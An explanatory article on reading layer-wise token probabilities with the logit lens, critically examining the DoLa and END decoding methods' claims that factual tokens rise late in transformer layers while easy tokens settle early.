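# How token probabilities change across transformer layers: do factual answers rise late while easy tokens stay flat?

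## How a probability is read from a middle layer

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and at each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model computes these probabilities in a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and more than a hundred in some large ones, and its output comes from the last layer. Since 2020, researchers have also had a simple way to read a provisional prediction from any layer. Reading the probability of one token, such as *Paris*, at every layer gives a curve of that probability against depth.

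Studies since 2023 have reported that names, dates and other tokens that require knowledge of the world seem to gain probability in the upper layers, while the probabilities of words that are predictable from grammar or nearby text seem to settle by the middle layers. If this pattern holds, it could help researchers find where factual recall happens and perhaps identify trustworthy answers. How far it holds depends a good deal on what the probability curve measures.

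### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, and different models split the same text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits the word "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each curve of probability against depth covers one token, so a four-token name has four curves, each at its own position in the text.

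The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The vector goes through the layers one after another. Each layer has two working parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe both parts as reading from a single running vector and adding their results back into it. This running vector is the residual stream. If h_l stands for its value after layer l, then

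h_l = h_{l−1} + (attention's addition) + (the feedforward network's addition)

Each layer therefore updates a running total. The total represents the current token in the early layers, but according to Jurafsky and Martin, it usually represents the next token in the late layers, because training rewards the model for predicting that token from the final total.

Turning the last vector into probabilities takes three operations. A final normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned gain and offset. The model then multiplies the result by its output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Every row yields one number, the token's score or logit. Softmax, finally, converts the logits z into probabilities:

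p(x) = exp(z_x) / Σ_y exp(z_y)

The softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every value positive, then divides by the total so that the values sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. A token's probability therefore depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own. *Paris* can gain probability because its own logit rose, or because the logits of *London* and *Rome* fell while its own stayed the same.

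### The logit lens

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the vector to come from the last layer. The logit lens applies the model's own final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream after any layer l:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

The resulting distribution over next tokens is the readout at layer l. At the last layer, the readout equals the model's actual output, so researchers can easily test their code by comparing the two. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid a word backfire, ran this test on every prompt.

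Some accounts omit the normalization, including the formula in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models. The omission matters because normalization removes the effect of the vector's length, so the readout depends only on its direction. Without normalization, doubling the vector's length would double the logits, and the same token would lead with a much higher probability.

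The method comes from a 2020 blog post by a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2. The readouts made sense well before the final layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave shallow guesses (words of the right part of speech or register), and later ones gave better guesses. By the middle layers, the token that GPT-2 would finally choose was usually ranked near the top, if not yet first. One test passage was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "aut", the middle layers favored "oreceptor" before the later ones settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the middle layers favored "million" and the final layers switched to a comma, but the correct token was "billion".

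A word that a reader could easily copy from earlier text can still settle late in a transformer. In one of the post's examples, a sentence about what people mean by "plasma" is followed by another that begins with the same few words, so "plasma" is the obvious continuation. GPT-2 did predict it, but the token ranked low until the very last layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes something similar when a model must continue an earlier pattern. The early and middle readouts can stay spread over many tokens, with the answer emerging only in the last few layers.

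According to the 2020 post, the lens works because layers add to the residual stream instead of rewriting it, which tends to keep the vectors in one coordinate system, and because the usual penalty on large weights during training favors many small steps over a few big ones. Neither guarantees that the lens will work. A model could rotate its vector at every layer, undo the rotations at the end and produce exactly the same output, and the lens would show gibberish until the rotations were undone. Jurafsky and Martin note more generally that training does not require the middle layers to be readable in this way.

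This problem is worst in the early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted the tokens that ranked first in early readouts by how common they are. Most came from outside the thousand most frequent, probably just because that group holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the paper describes such early guesses as hard to trust. The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, ranks common words first in these layers instead. Even with a good readout, a token that leads at layer 10 may lose its place later, as Lincroft and colleagues note, and information that later layers rely on may never show up as a leading token.

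### What studies plot

For a model with L layers, the probability trajectory of a token x is the sequence p_1(x), p_2(x), ..., p_L(x). *Semantic Gravity Wells* traced trajectories through a model with 28 layers, numbered from 0. The probability of the forbidden word stayed near zero through layer 21 regardless of the instruction or outcome, and the curves separated only in layers 22 to 27. Trajectories don't always rise steadily. When the model obeyed, the forbidden word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. Each point on a trajectory is a separate reading, and *IG-Lens* (2026), which proposes a way to divide the final probability among the layers, notes that the sum of logit-lens readings over layers has no meaning.

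Many studies instead plot the log-probability, log p_l(x), which spreads out small values. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 covers the same distance as one from 0.1 to 1. The log-probability also compresses values near 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of a Llama-2 model instructed not to give the correct answer, calculates that going from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), rise by about 9.2 over the same range.

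Rank is the token's position when the readout lists all tokens from most to least probable. A top-ranked token can still have a low probability: *LLM Microscope* (2025) notes that in an ambiguous context it may be only 0.01. A token can also stay in first place while its probability grows. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, read GPT-2 layer by layer on a sentence about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The word "in" after "figure" and the word "of" after "field" each took first place in an early layer and kept it, while their probabilities continued rising to nearly 100%. Both are function words, the standard example of easy tokens. This is one sentence in one small model, but it shows that easy tokens can look flat by rank while their probabilities rise, so a claim that they stay flat should specify which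 measure it uses.

Ranks can also be summarized by two layers. The first-crossing layer is the earliest layer at which a token reaches some threshold, such as first place or the top ten. The settling layer is the one from which the token stays in first place until the output. Kongmanee measured the distance between the layer where the right answer first reached first place and the layer where it settled, on questions that came with several documents. The distance was larger on average when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, so reporting only one of the two layers would have hidden part of the result. A rank also depends on which tokens are compared. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) ranks only the four options of a multiple-choice question, so tens of thousands of other tokens could still be ahead of the option in first place.

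Probability, log-probability and rank all follow one token. A divergence compares whole distributions, usually the readout at layer l with the one at the last layer. The 2020 post used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

and its plots suggested that the input token vanished from the readouts almost at once, in a single jump after the first layer. Commenters objected that KL is not symmetric and is no true distance. When nostalgebraist plotted the divergence from the input as well as from the output, the jump was still there but far smaller. Later work often uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average M = ½(P + Q):

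JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

This measure is symmetric. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. When each layer is compared with the last one, the measure must reach zero by the last layer, but it gets there later for some tokens than for others.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show that these measures can highlight different layers of the same computation. They had GPT-2 medium complete a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, copied internal vectors from a run on one prompt into a run on another (activation patching), and scored the effect at each layer in several ways. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and hardly changed otherwise. Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference (the right answer's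 logit minus a wrong one's) came with a large increase in probability. The log-probability then leveled off, although the logit difference could still grow. The choice of measure can also affect which words appear important. In a patching study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the sentence's subject appeared more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

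### One token and one rival

A case with only two candidate tokens makes the reason plain. Suppose *Paris* competes with *London* and nothing else, and let g be the logit of *Paris* minus the logit of *London*. Softmax then reduces to

p(Paris) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

so g is the log-odds of *Paris* over *London*, an identity that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives as a reason for measuring logit differences in the first place. Now take five successive layers, with the gap growing by 2 from each to the next. In one run *Paris* starts behind its rival, and in the other it starts ahead. Log-probabilities are in nats, and the JSD compares each layer with the last layer of the same run, in base 2.

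| Run | Gap g | Probability | Log-probability | Rank | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts behind | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 2 | 0.87 |
| | −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 2 | 0.66 |
| | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | tie | 0.26 |
| | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 1 | 0.03 |
| | 4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Starts ahead | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 1 | 0.009 |
| | 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 1 | 0.001 |
| | 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| | 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 | 1 | 0.00001 |
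| | 12 | 0.999994 | −0.000006 | 1 | 0 |

The gap grows by eight logits in both runs, but the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.98 in one and stays above 0.98 in the other, where it would look like a flat line at the top of an ordinary plot. Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb is that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In the table, raising the gap from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 2.

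Log-probability, rank and JSD also have this ceiling. Log-probability flattens in the same place, and rank stops changing once the token ranks first. JSD covers the whole distribution, but it is still almost a hundred times smaller at the start of the run that begins ahead than at the start of the other. Only the logit gap shows equal steps, which is why *Forbidden Facts* argues for log-odds. However, the gap widens just as much when the rival's logit falls as when the right answer's logit rises, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two tokens separately.

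Plots of probability also hide changes near 0. When the logit gap climbs from −12 to −4, the probability rises from 0.000006 to 0.02, which is barely visible on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reads its near-zero curves up to layer 21 as a sign that the forbidden word is "not yet activated", but a steady climb in the logits could produce the same curves. Log-probability would show this climb, rising from −12 to about −4, because it hides changes only when the probability is near 1.

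With a full vocabulary, the calculation is the same except that the single competing logit is replaced by log Σ exp(z_y), which combines the logits of every token y other than x. An easy token with a flat trajectory may have had a logit far above this combined term since the middle layers, with later layers still widening the gap. A factual token's probability rises steeply in the late layers where its logit reaches the combined term. Most of the logit's increase relative to that term may have come earlier, when the token's probability was too small to see.

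### Three contrasts

Research on these curves makes three different comparisons, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

Comparing factual tokens with easy tokens means comparing different positions in a text. In a sentence about a Nobel Prize, the year and the word "in" before it are at separate positions, and each competes with a different set of tokens. Easy tokens tend to start with a higher probability, so the upper limit of 1 affects this comparison more than most. Studies also define "factual" and "easy" differently.

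A study that compares correct answers with wrong ones has to track several candidate tokens at a single position. A model asked for the capital of Washington State may give some probability to both *Olympia* and *Seattle*. Both are city names and count as factual tokens under any reasonable definition. If the probabilities of names generally rise late, that of *Seattle* may rise late too, and then the timing would not show which answer is correct.

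One token's probability can stay the same while the rest of the distribution changes. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.30 at both a middle layer and the last layer, while the other 0.70 moves from one rival token to another. The JSD between the two readouts is then 0.7 out of a possible 1. A JSD close to zero, however, does mean that every token's probability is close to its final value. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported late change for names and dates, but it measured this change with JSD, and a high JSD does not show which candidate tokens' probabilities changed or whether they went up or down.

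## The 2023 observation on LLaMA-7B

Chuang and colleagues from MIT and Microsoft wanted language models to state fewer falsehoods. They posted their paper, DoLa, on 7 September 2023, revised it in March 2024 and published it that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Earlier research on BERT, an older language model, had given them reasons to look for facts in the upper layers. One study had found mostly grammatical information in the early layers and more about meaning in the later ones. Another had found neurons tied to particular facts mainly in the topmost layers. DoLa's own evidence is a drawing, a heat map for a single answer and a count over news sentences. The heat map and the count come from LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, and the count appears only in the revised version.

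### Olympia and Seattle

The drawing follows two candidate tokens for the capital of Washington State. *Seattle*, the wrong answer, has a high and roughly constant probability at every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence grammatically. *Olympia*, the right answer, gains probability gradually from lower to higher layers. The 2023 caption introduced the curves with "We observe". The revised caption drops those words and calls the figure an illustration. Neither caption names a model, and the paper does not count how many other questions behave the same way. The drawing is therefore best taken as an illustration of the idea behind DoLa, which is that if right answers rise while plausible wrong ones stay level, comparing an early layer with the last one could help tell them apart.

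### One answer, layer by layer

Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. The model answered that Wole Soyinka was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, in 1986. For every token in this answer, they read a next-token distribution from each even-numbered layer and computed its JSD from the final output. The heat map shows these measured values, with one column for each token and one row for each of these layers, from 0 to 30. Layer 0 is the word embedding, the vector that enters the first transformer layer.

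They found that the JSD was still very high in the upper layers for *Wole Soyinka* and *1986*. For function words (*was*, *the*, *to*, *in*) and words copied from the question (*first Nigerian*, *Nobel Prize*), it became very small from the middle layers on. They concluded that LLaMA's predictions for these easy tokens were already fixed by then. In 2023 they placed this point in the early layers, and in the revision they moved it to the middle layers.

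The drawing and the heat map support different claims. In the drawing, the flat token is *Seattle*, a plausible wrong answer that competes with the right one for the same position. In the heat map, the flat tokens are function words and copied words, which are correct tokens at other positions. No column can track a wrong answer, because JSD does not separate the candidate tokens at a position. If LLaMA had named Chinua Achebe, a Nigerian novelist who never won the prize, the columns for his name might have looked just like those for Soyinka's.

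"Flat" also has two meanings here. *Seattle* is flat because its own probability stays about the same while the rest of the distribution changes, whereas the column for *the* is flat because the whole distribution has almost reached its final form.

For factual tokens, Chuang and colleagues suggest that the late change is "potentially" the model adding factual knowledge to its prediction. On their conference poster, they hypothesize that contrasting layers amplifies this knowledge, but they list its tendency to be in the higher layers as an observation. The heat map can't show whether the upper layers add the knowledge, because JSD would also stay high if the middle layers had already retrieved the name and the upper layers only raised its probability. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite studies of transformer circuits in which the upper layers amplify probabilities that earlier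 layers had shaped.

Chuang and colleagues multiplied the values in the heat map by 100,000, which is odd for a measure that can normally reach 1. The DoLa code distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, may explain why. It averages the terms of the divergence over the vocabulary instead of adding them up, which makes every value tens of thousands of times smaller but doesn't change which layer has the largest value. The code also computes KL(M‖P) instead of the standard KL(P‖M), where P is one of the two distributions being compared and M is their average. The reversed form has no upper limit and can rank layers differently. If the heat map came from the same calculation, its values are only comparable with one another.

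The readout also differs from the standard logit lens. Chuang and colleagues' formula applies the output layer to a middle layer's vector without mentioning the final normalization, and Hugging Face's code omits it. Some of the change between layers may therefore come from the vector growing longer, which does not reorder the candidate tokens.

Yu and colleagues made similar heat maps for layers 16 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model with 32 layers. In an answer that named Alexander Graham Bell, the divergence for *Alexander* was still 0.63 at layer 30, on the scale of that map, whereas for *Bell* it had fallen to zero by layer 26. This makes sense, since *Bell* is easy to guess after *Alexander Graham*. But the letter "A" and the colon that introduced the answer were still changing late, even though they are easy tokens that serve only as formatting. Their values at layer 30 were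 1.00 and 0.93, higher than the value for *Alexander*.

### A count over news sentences

One question and answer can't establish a pattern, so in the revision Chuang and colleagues added a count. They used the validation set of CoNLL-2003, about 3,250 examples of news text in which annotators had marked the names. LLaMA-7B read this text with teacher forcing, meaning that it predicted each next token and the researchers then gave it the true one, regardless of its prediction. For each position, they recorded which even-numbered layer had the largest JSD from the final output, which they call the critical layer. They split the positions by whether the true next token belonged to a named entity.

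| Layer furthest from the output | Other tokens | Entity tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.55% | 35.56% |
| 2 | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 0.36% | 0.94% |
| 6 | 0.14% | 0.94% |
| 8 | 0.27% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.05% |
| 12 | 0.65% | 2.10% |
| 14 | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| 18 | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 0.47% | 1.69% |
| 22 | 1.76% | 9.69% |
| 24 | 2.62% | 10.38% |
| 26 | 2.17% | 2.08% |
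| 28 | 2.11% | 10.06% |
| 30 | 12.98% | 25.40% |

Layers 22 to 30 account for about 58% of entity tokens but only 22% of other tokens. Almost all the rest fall on layer 0, and layers 2 to 20 account for only about 7% of entity tokens and 3% of the others.

It is natural for layer 0 to be furthest from the output, because attention has not yet brought in anything from the rest of the sentence. The last row is surprising because it shows that for a quarter of the entity tokens, the readout at layer 30, two layers before the end, was further from the output than the readout of the bare word embedding. In these cases, the distribution changed a lot in the last two layers rather than approaching its final form steadily. This happened about twice as often for entity tokens as for other tokens, which is the best evidence in the paper that predictions develop differently for names and ordinary words.

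The count is much weaker evidence of when a prediction settles. Two hypothetical tokens could both start with a JSD of 0.90 at layer 0. The first token's JSD drops to 0.05 by layer 16 and stays there, while the second's is still 0.85 at layer 30. The first settles early and the second very late, but both would be counted in the same row of the table because their maximum is at layer 0. The 75.55% of other tokens and the 35.56% of entity tokens in that row may therefore each include many that were still changing near the end. The table records only the layer where the JSD was largest, so it doesn't test the heat map's second pattern, that the JSD of easy tokens is small from the middle layers on.

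The table doesn't contain probability trajectories either. It gives one layer number per position, and like any result based on JSD, that number doesn't show whether a given token gained or lost probability.

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are noisy. LLaMA did not write the text, so the true next token may be of a different kind from the one it was predicting. Suppose a news sentence reads "The minister flew to the coast". After "to", the model might put most of its probability on city names, but the true next token is *the*, so the position counts as a non-entity. The reverse can also happen. The researchers note that labeling LLaMA's own output by hand would have been more accurate but more expensive. If the labeling errors were random, they would make the groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than the one in the table.

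The categories also don't match those of the heat map. CoNLL-2003 marks people, places, organizations and a miscellaneous group that includes nationalities, but it does not mark dates. Under its rules, *1986* would count as a non-entity, although it is one of the heat map's two examples of a factual token. *Nigerian* would count as an entity even where the model could copy it from the question. Names in news text are also harder to predict than most other words, and the count does not compare them with ordinary words that are equally hard, so the difference might come from difficulty in general rather than from knowledge of the world.

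### From the observation to a decoding rule

DoLa uses the late change to pick the next token. Let q_j be the distribution read from layer j and q_N the final one. At every step, the method first chooses the layer M whose readout is furthest from the output:

M = the layer j in J with the largest JSD(q_N, q_j)

J is a limited set of candidate layers. For LLaMA-7B, Chuang and colleagues divided the layers into a lower half (0 to 14) and an upper half (16 to 30), considered only even-numbered layers to save computation, and used validation data to choose the better half for each task. They take the most distant layer because the model must have changed its prediction considerably after it, and may have added facts in those later layers.

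The method then compares the two readouts. It gives each token x a score equal to the logarithm of the ratio between its final and its earlier probability:

F(x) = log [q_N(x) / q_M(x)]

This subtraction comes from contrastive decoding, an earlier method that compares a large model with a smaller one. DoLa replaces the small model with an earlier layer of the same model. A softmax turns the scores into new probabilities, and since exp(log r) is just r, the result is the ratio itself, divided by the sum of all the ratios:

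p̂(x) = [q_N(x) / q_M(x)] / Σ_y [q_N(y) / q_M(y)]

The sum does not run over the whole vocabulary. It includes only tokens that pass a plausibility cutoff, which requires a final probability of at least a tenth of the leading token's:

q_N(x) ≥ 0.1 × max_w q_N(w)

All other tokens get a new probability of zero.

For the capital of Washington State, suppose, with invented numbers, that the final layer gives *Seattle* 0.40 and *Olympia* 0.30, and the earlier layer gave them 0.38 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding that picks the most probable token would output *Seattle*. The cutoff is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so both cities pass, and we assume the remaining 0.30 is spread over tokens that each fall below it. The ratio is 0.40/0.38, or about 1.05, for *Seattle* and 0.30/0.05 = 6 for *Olympia*. Dividing each ratio by their sum of 7.05 gives *Seattle* a new probability of about 0.15 and *Olympia* about 0.85,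 so the method outputs *Olympia*.

Whether *Olympia* overtakes *Seattle* depends on how strongly the earlier log-probability is weighted. Yu and colleagues, whose own method contrasts the full model with a copy that skips some layers, multiply it by a factor λ before subtracting it. In DoLa, λ is 1. With the numbers above, *Olympia* overtakes *Seattle* once λ exceeds about 0.14. Yu and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.3 on most of their question-answering tasks, and a λ of 0.1 would have left *Seattle* ahead.

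The formula doesn't identify the true answer. If the earlier probabilities had been 0.05 for *Seattle* and 0.38 for *Olympia*, the method would have favored *Seattle* even more strongly than the final layer does. A third city could also win. If *Tacoma* had risen from 0.001 to 0.05, it would have passed the cutoff with a ratio of 50 and taken almost 88% of the new probability, though the final layer gives it one-eighth the probability of *Seattle*. DoLa helps only where the probabilities of right answers grow by a larger factor than those of plausible wrong ones. Chuang and colleagues reported gains of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but such scores are only indirect evidence about how the probabilities of right and wrong answers rise.

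### Why easy tokens need the cutoff

A token that was already probable at the earlier layer can't become much more probable. Suppose the next word is clearly *the*, with a probability of 0.97 at the earlier layer and 0.98 at the end, a ratio of only 1.01. An absurd token may have gone from 0.0000001 to 0.00001, a ratio of 100. Without a cutoff, new probabilities based on these ratios would make the absurd token nearly a hundred times as likely as *the*, and the model would write nonsense.

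Chuang and colleagues describe two separate errors that the cutoff prevents. Without it, the method would reward implausible tokens, because tiny probabilities fluctuate a great deal between layers, and it would penalize a confident, correct choice, because its probability hardly changes. In the example, the cutoff is 0.098, which only *the* reaches, so *the* gets a new probability of 1.

The same thing happens whenever the leading token's final probability p is above about 0.91. The other tokens then share 1 − p, which is less than the cutoff of 0.1p, so none of them can pass and DoLa changes nothing. The cutoff protects less well where the model is less certain. Suppose that after "the Nobel Prize" the word *in* has a probability of 0.85 at both layers, while *for* rises from 0.03 to 0.09. The cutoff is 0.085, so *for* just passes. Its ratio is 3 against 1 for *in*, so it takes 75% of the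 new probability and displaces *in*, a function word with a much higher final probability.

This may be why the best set of layers depended on the task. The upper half worked better on TruthfulQA, where the answers are short and often depend on one fact. The lower half worked better on FACTOR, where the model chooses among full-sentence continuations, and on math problems that require long reasoning. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to the many non-factual tokens in long texts, which do not need a contrast with the upper layers. DoLa also sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences, especially in long reasoning, so they added a repetition penalty.

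### Which layer the rule picks

DoLa chooses a contrast layer separately for each token because predictions in the heat map change at different depths. In later tests, the chosen layer varied much less. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, applied the rule to LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, with the upper half of the layers as candidates, it chose layer 16, the lowest one available, in more than 80% of cases. Yu and colleagues found the same on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the rule chose layer 16 from the upper half and layer 0 from the lower half, whether or not the token was factual. If the JSD shrinks with depth, the lowest layer in any block has the largest value, so choosing a layer for each token amounts to using one fixed layer.

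This result is hard to reconcile with the count on news text. If a token was furthest from the output at layer 22 or later when all layers were compared, it must also be furthest there when only layers 16 to 30 are compared. So the rule could have selected layer 16 for at most 41% of the entity tokens in CoNLL-2003 and at most 78% of the others. Sakai and colleagues' figure is higher than both. Either the tokens in TruthfulQA behave differently from those in news text, or the two calculations differ in some detail. Either way, the percentages in the CoNLL-2003 table do not describe LLaMA-7B on text in general.

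The contrast layer may also contain very little information. On 1,000 trivia questions, Yu and colleagues measured the entropy of DoLa's early readouts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is how widely the readouts spread probability across tokens. It averaged 11.75 nats, compared with 1.37 for the final output. A perfectly even distribution over the model's 128,256 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76. On average, the top 25 tokens in the early readout and the top 25 in the final output had fewer than one token in common.

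The missing normalization probably contributes to this. In one example from Yu and colleagues, every early logit was below 0.3, and a token with a logit of 0.3 is only 1.35 times as likely as one with a logit of 0. Yu and colleagues used Hugging Face's implementation, without the normalization, for their text-generation tests.

The contrast has almost no effect when the early readout spreads probability evenly across tokens. Every token then has the same q_M(x), which cancels out of the formula, leaving the final probabilities rescaled over the tokens that passed the cutoff. With final probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, *Seattle* would get 0.57 and *Olympia* 0.43, and the model would still give the wrong answer. *Olympia* wins in the worked example only because the earlier layer already gave *Seattle* 0.38 and *Olympia* 0.05. A measured example would require each candidate's probability at each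 layer, which neither the heat map nor the count provides.

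## Following each candidate token in LLaMA-2-7B

To find out whether *Olympia* gains on *Seattle*, a study has to follow both names at the same position. In *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (February 2025) followed candidate tokens this way in LLaMA-2-7B, the 32-layer successor to the model in DoLa's heat map. They state directly that the probabilities of tokens "associated with factual knowledge and answer correctness" grow sharply in the higher layers, while those of other tokens grow gently. This combines the claim that factual tokens rise more sharply than other kinds of token with the claim that correct answers rise more sharply than wrong ones. Their example partly supports the first claim and offers little evidence on the second.

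### Thirteen ways to begin an answer

Wu and colleagues asked the model which famous person started the 1911 Revolution. It answered that Sun Yat-sen was the famous person who started the Chinese Revolution of 1911.

One of their heat maps repeats DoLa's measurement on this answer, using KL divergence instead of JSD. Like Chuang and colleagues, they see the distribution keep changing in the higher layers for *Sun Yat-sen*, *Chinese Revolution* and *1911*, and stay stable for the rest. At layer 28, the divergence from the final layer was 0.84 for *Sun* but at most 0.02 for *famous*, *person* and *who*. The highest value at that layer was 2.28, for the "9" in *1911*. The model could have copied both the whole date and *famous person* from the question, yet the date settled late and *famous person* settled early.

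The second heat map is the new part. It follows 13 tokens that could have begun the answer, from layer 16 to layer 30. According to Wu and colleagues, the names and titles among them (*Li*, *Ma*, *Lin*, *Dr*, *Sun*, *Chen*) grow sharply from a low start and the others grow gently. They describe the values as probabilities, but the numbers run from below zero up to 12, so they must be logits. Here are seven of the 13 tokens at five of the layers:

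| Layer | *Sun* | *Ma* | *Li* | *Chen* | *Dr* | *The* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 23 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 26 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

Between layers 20 and 26, the numbers fit the description well. The surnames start behind *The* and *I*, gain about four logits or more, and catch up with or pass them. *Sun* takes first place at layer 24 and keeps it. But *Li*, *Ma* and *Chen*, which begin other people's names, also climb, and at layer 23 *Li* is only 0.1 behind *Sun*. A steep rise in these layers shows that the model is moving toward a Chinese surname, but not which surname is right. *Sun* does rise furthest, but it is also the token the model output, so it would have to end up highest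 whether or not it was correct.

After layer 26 the contrast reverses. *The* gains 4.9 logits and *I* gains 5.0, more than *Sun* (4.3), *Ma* (3.4), *Li* (1.7) or *Chen* (0.6). Only *Dr* gains more, with 5.8. *The* and *I* are function words, which are among the easiest tokens, and on this map most of their rise comes at the very end. If "late" meant only the last few layers, the conclusion would be that function words rise late and surnames don't.

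Logits also give a misleading picture of probabilities. If the 13 tokens were the only candidates, softmax would give *Sun* about 4% at layer 17, 70% at layer 26 and 82% at layer 30. Between layers 26 and 30, *Li*'s logit rises from 4.8 to 6.5, but its probability would fall from about 4% to 0.3% because the logits of *Sun* and *The* rise more. The real probabilities also depend on the rest of the 32,000-token vocabulary, which the map doesn't show.

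All 13 logits rise, and there are two mundane reasons to expect that. Wu and colleagues chose the tokens for their high final probabilities, and tokens chosen that way will usually have had lower logits in earlier layers. Their readout formula, like DoLa's, also omits the final normalization, so part of the shared rise may only reflect the hidden-state vector getting longer across layers.

The map covers one position in one answer, but Yu and colleagues cite the result in their survey of decoding methods as a finding about factual tokens in general. Wu and colleagues are more careful. They list among their limitations that they have no clear definition of a "factual token" and have not explored the mechanism behind the pattern. The lack of a definition matters even in this example. They count *Dr* as a named entity but not *Chair*, perhaps the start of *Chairman*, although the two rose by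 similar amounts from layer 17 to layer 30, *Dr* from 0.4 to 7.7 and *Chair* from 0.1 to 7.3.

### Cross-layer entropy

DoLa compares the final layer's token probabilities with those from one earlier layer, which is the same for every candidate token. Wu and colleagues object that candidates' probabilities rise at different depths, so comparing against a single layer can miss one candidate's rise and exaggerate another's. Their method, END (cross-layer Entropy eNhanced Decoding), scores each candidate separately, based on how its probability changes across layers.

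It starts from the token's probabilities over a set S of middle and upper layers and divides each by their sum:

q_l(x) = p_l(x) / Σ_{i∈S} p_i(x)

The results add up to 1, so they form a distribution over layers. For a token whose probability never changes, every layer has an equal share. For a token that shoots up at the end, nearly all of the share is in the last layer or two. The entropy of this distribution measures how evenly the shares are spread:

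H(x) = −Σ_{l∈S} q_l(x) log q_l(x)

Unlike the entropy of a readout, this one runs over layers and not over tokens. It is zero if a single layer holds everything and log n if n layers hold equal shares. END then multiplies the token's final probability by a factor that shrinks as the entropy grows:

score(x) = e^{−λH(x)} · p_N(x)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is 1, END divides the final probability by e^{H}, the effective number of layers that share the token's probability.

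Take five layers and λ = 1, with invented probabilities. Token A is flat and token B rises late:

| Token | Probability at the five layers | H | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.06, 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

B's probabilities add up to 0.40, so its shares are 0.025, 0.025, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.75, and their entropy is 0.83. Ordinary decoding would pick A, by 0.35 to 0.30, but END picks B.

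The printed formula for the entropy lacks a minus sign, which the method needs to work as described. Without it, the two entropies become −1.61 and −0.83, the multipliers become 5 and 2.3, and the scores become 1.75 for A and 0.69 for B, so the method would reward flat tokens. Wu and colleagues also write that a low value means a sharp trajectory, which is true only with the minus sign, so the omission is almost certainly a misprint.

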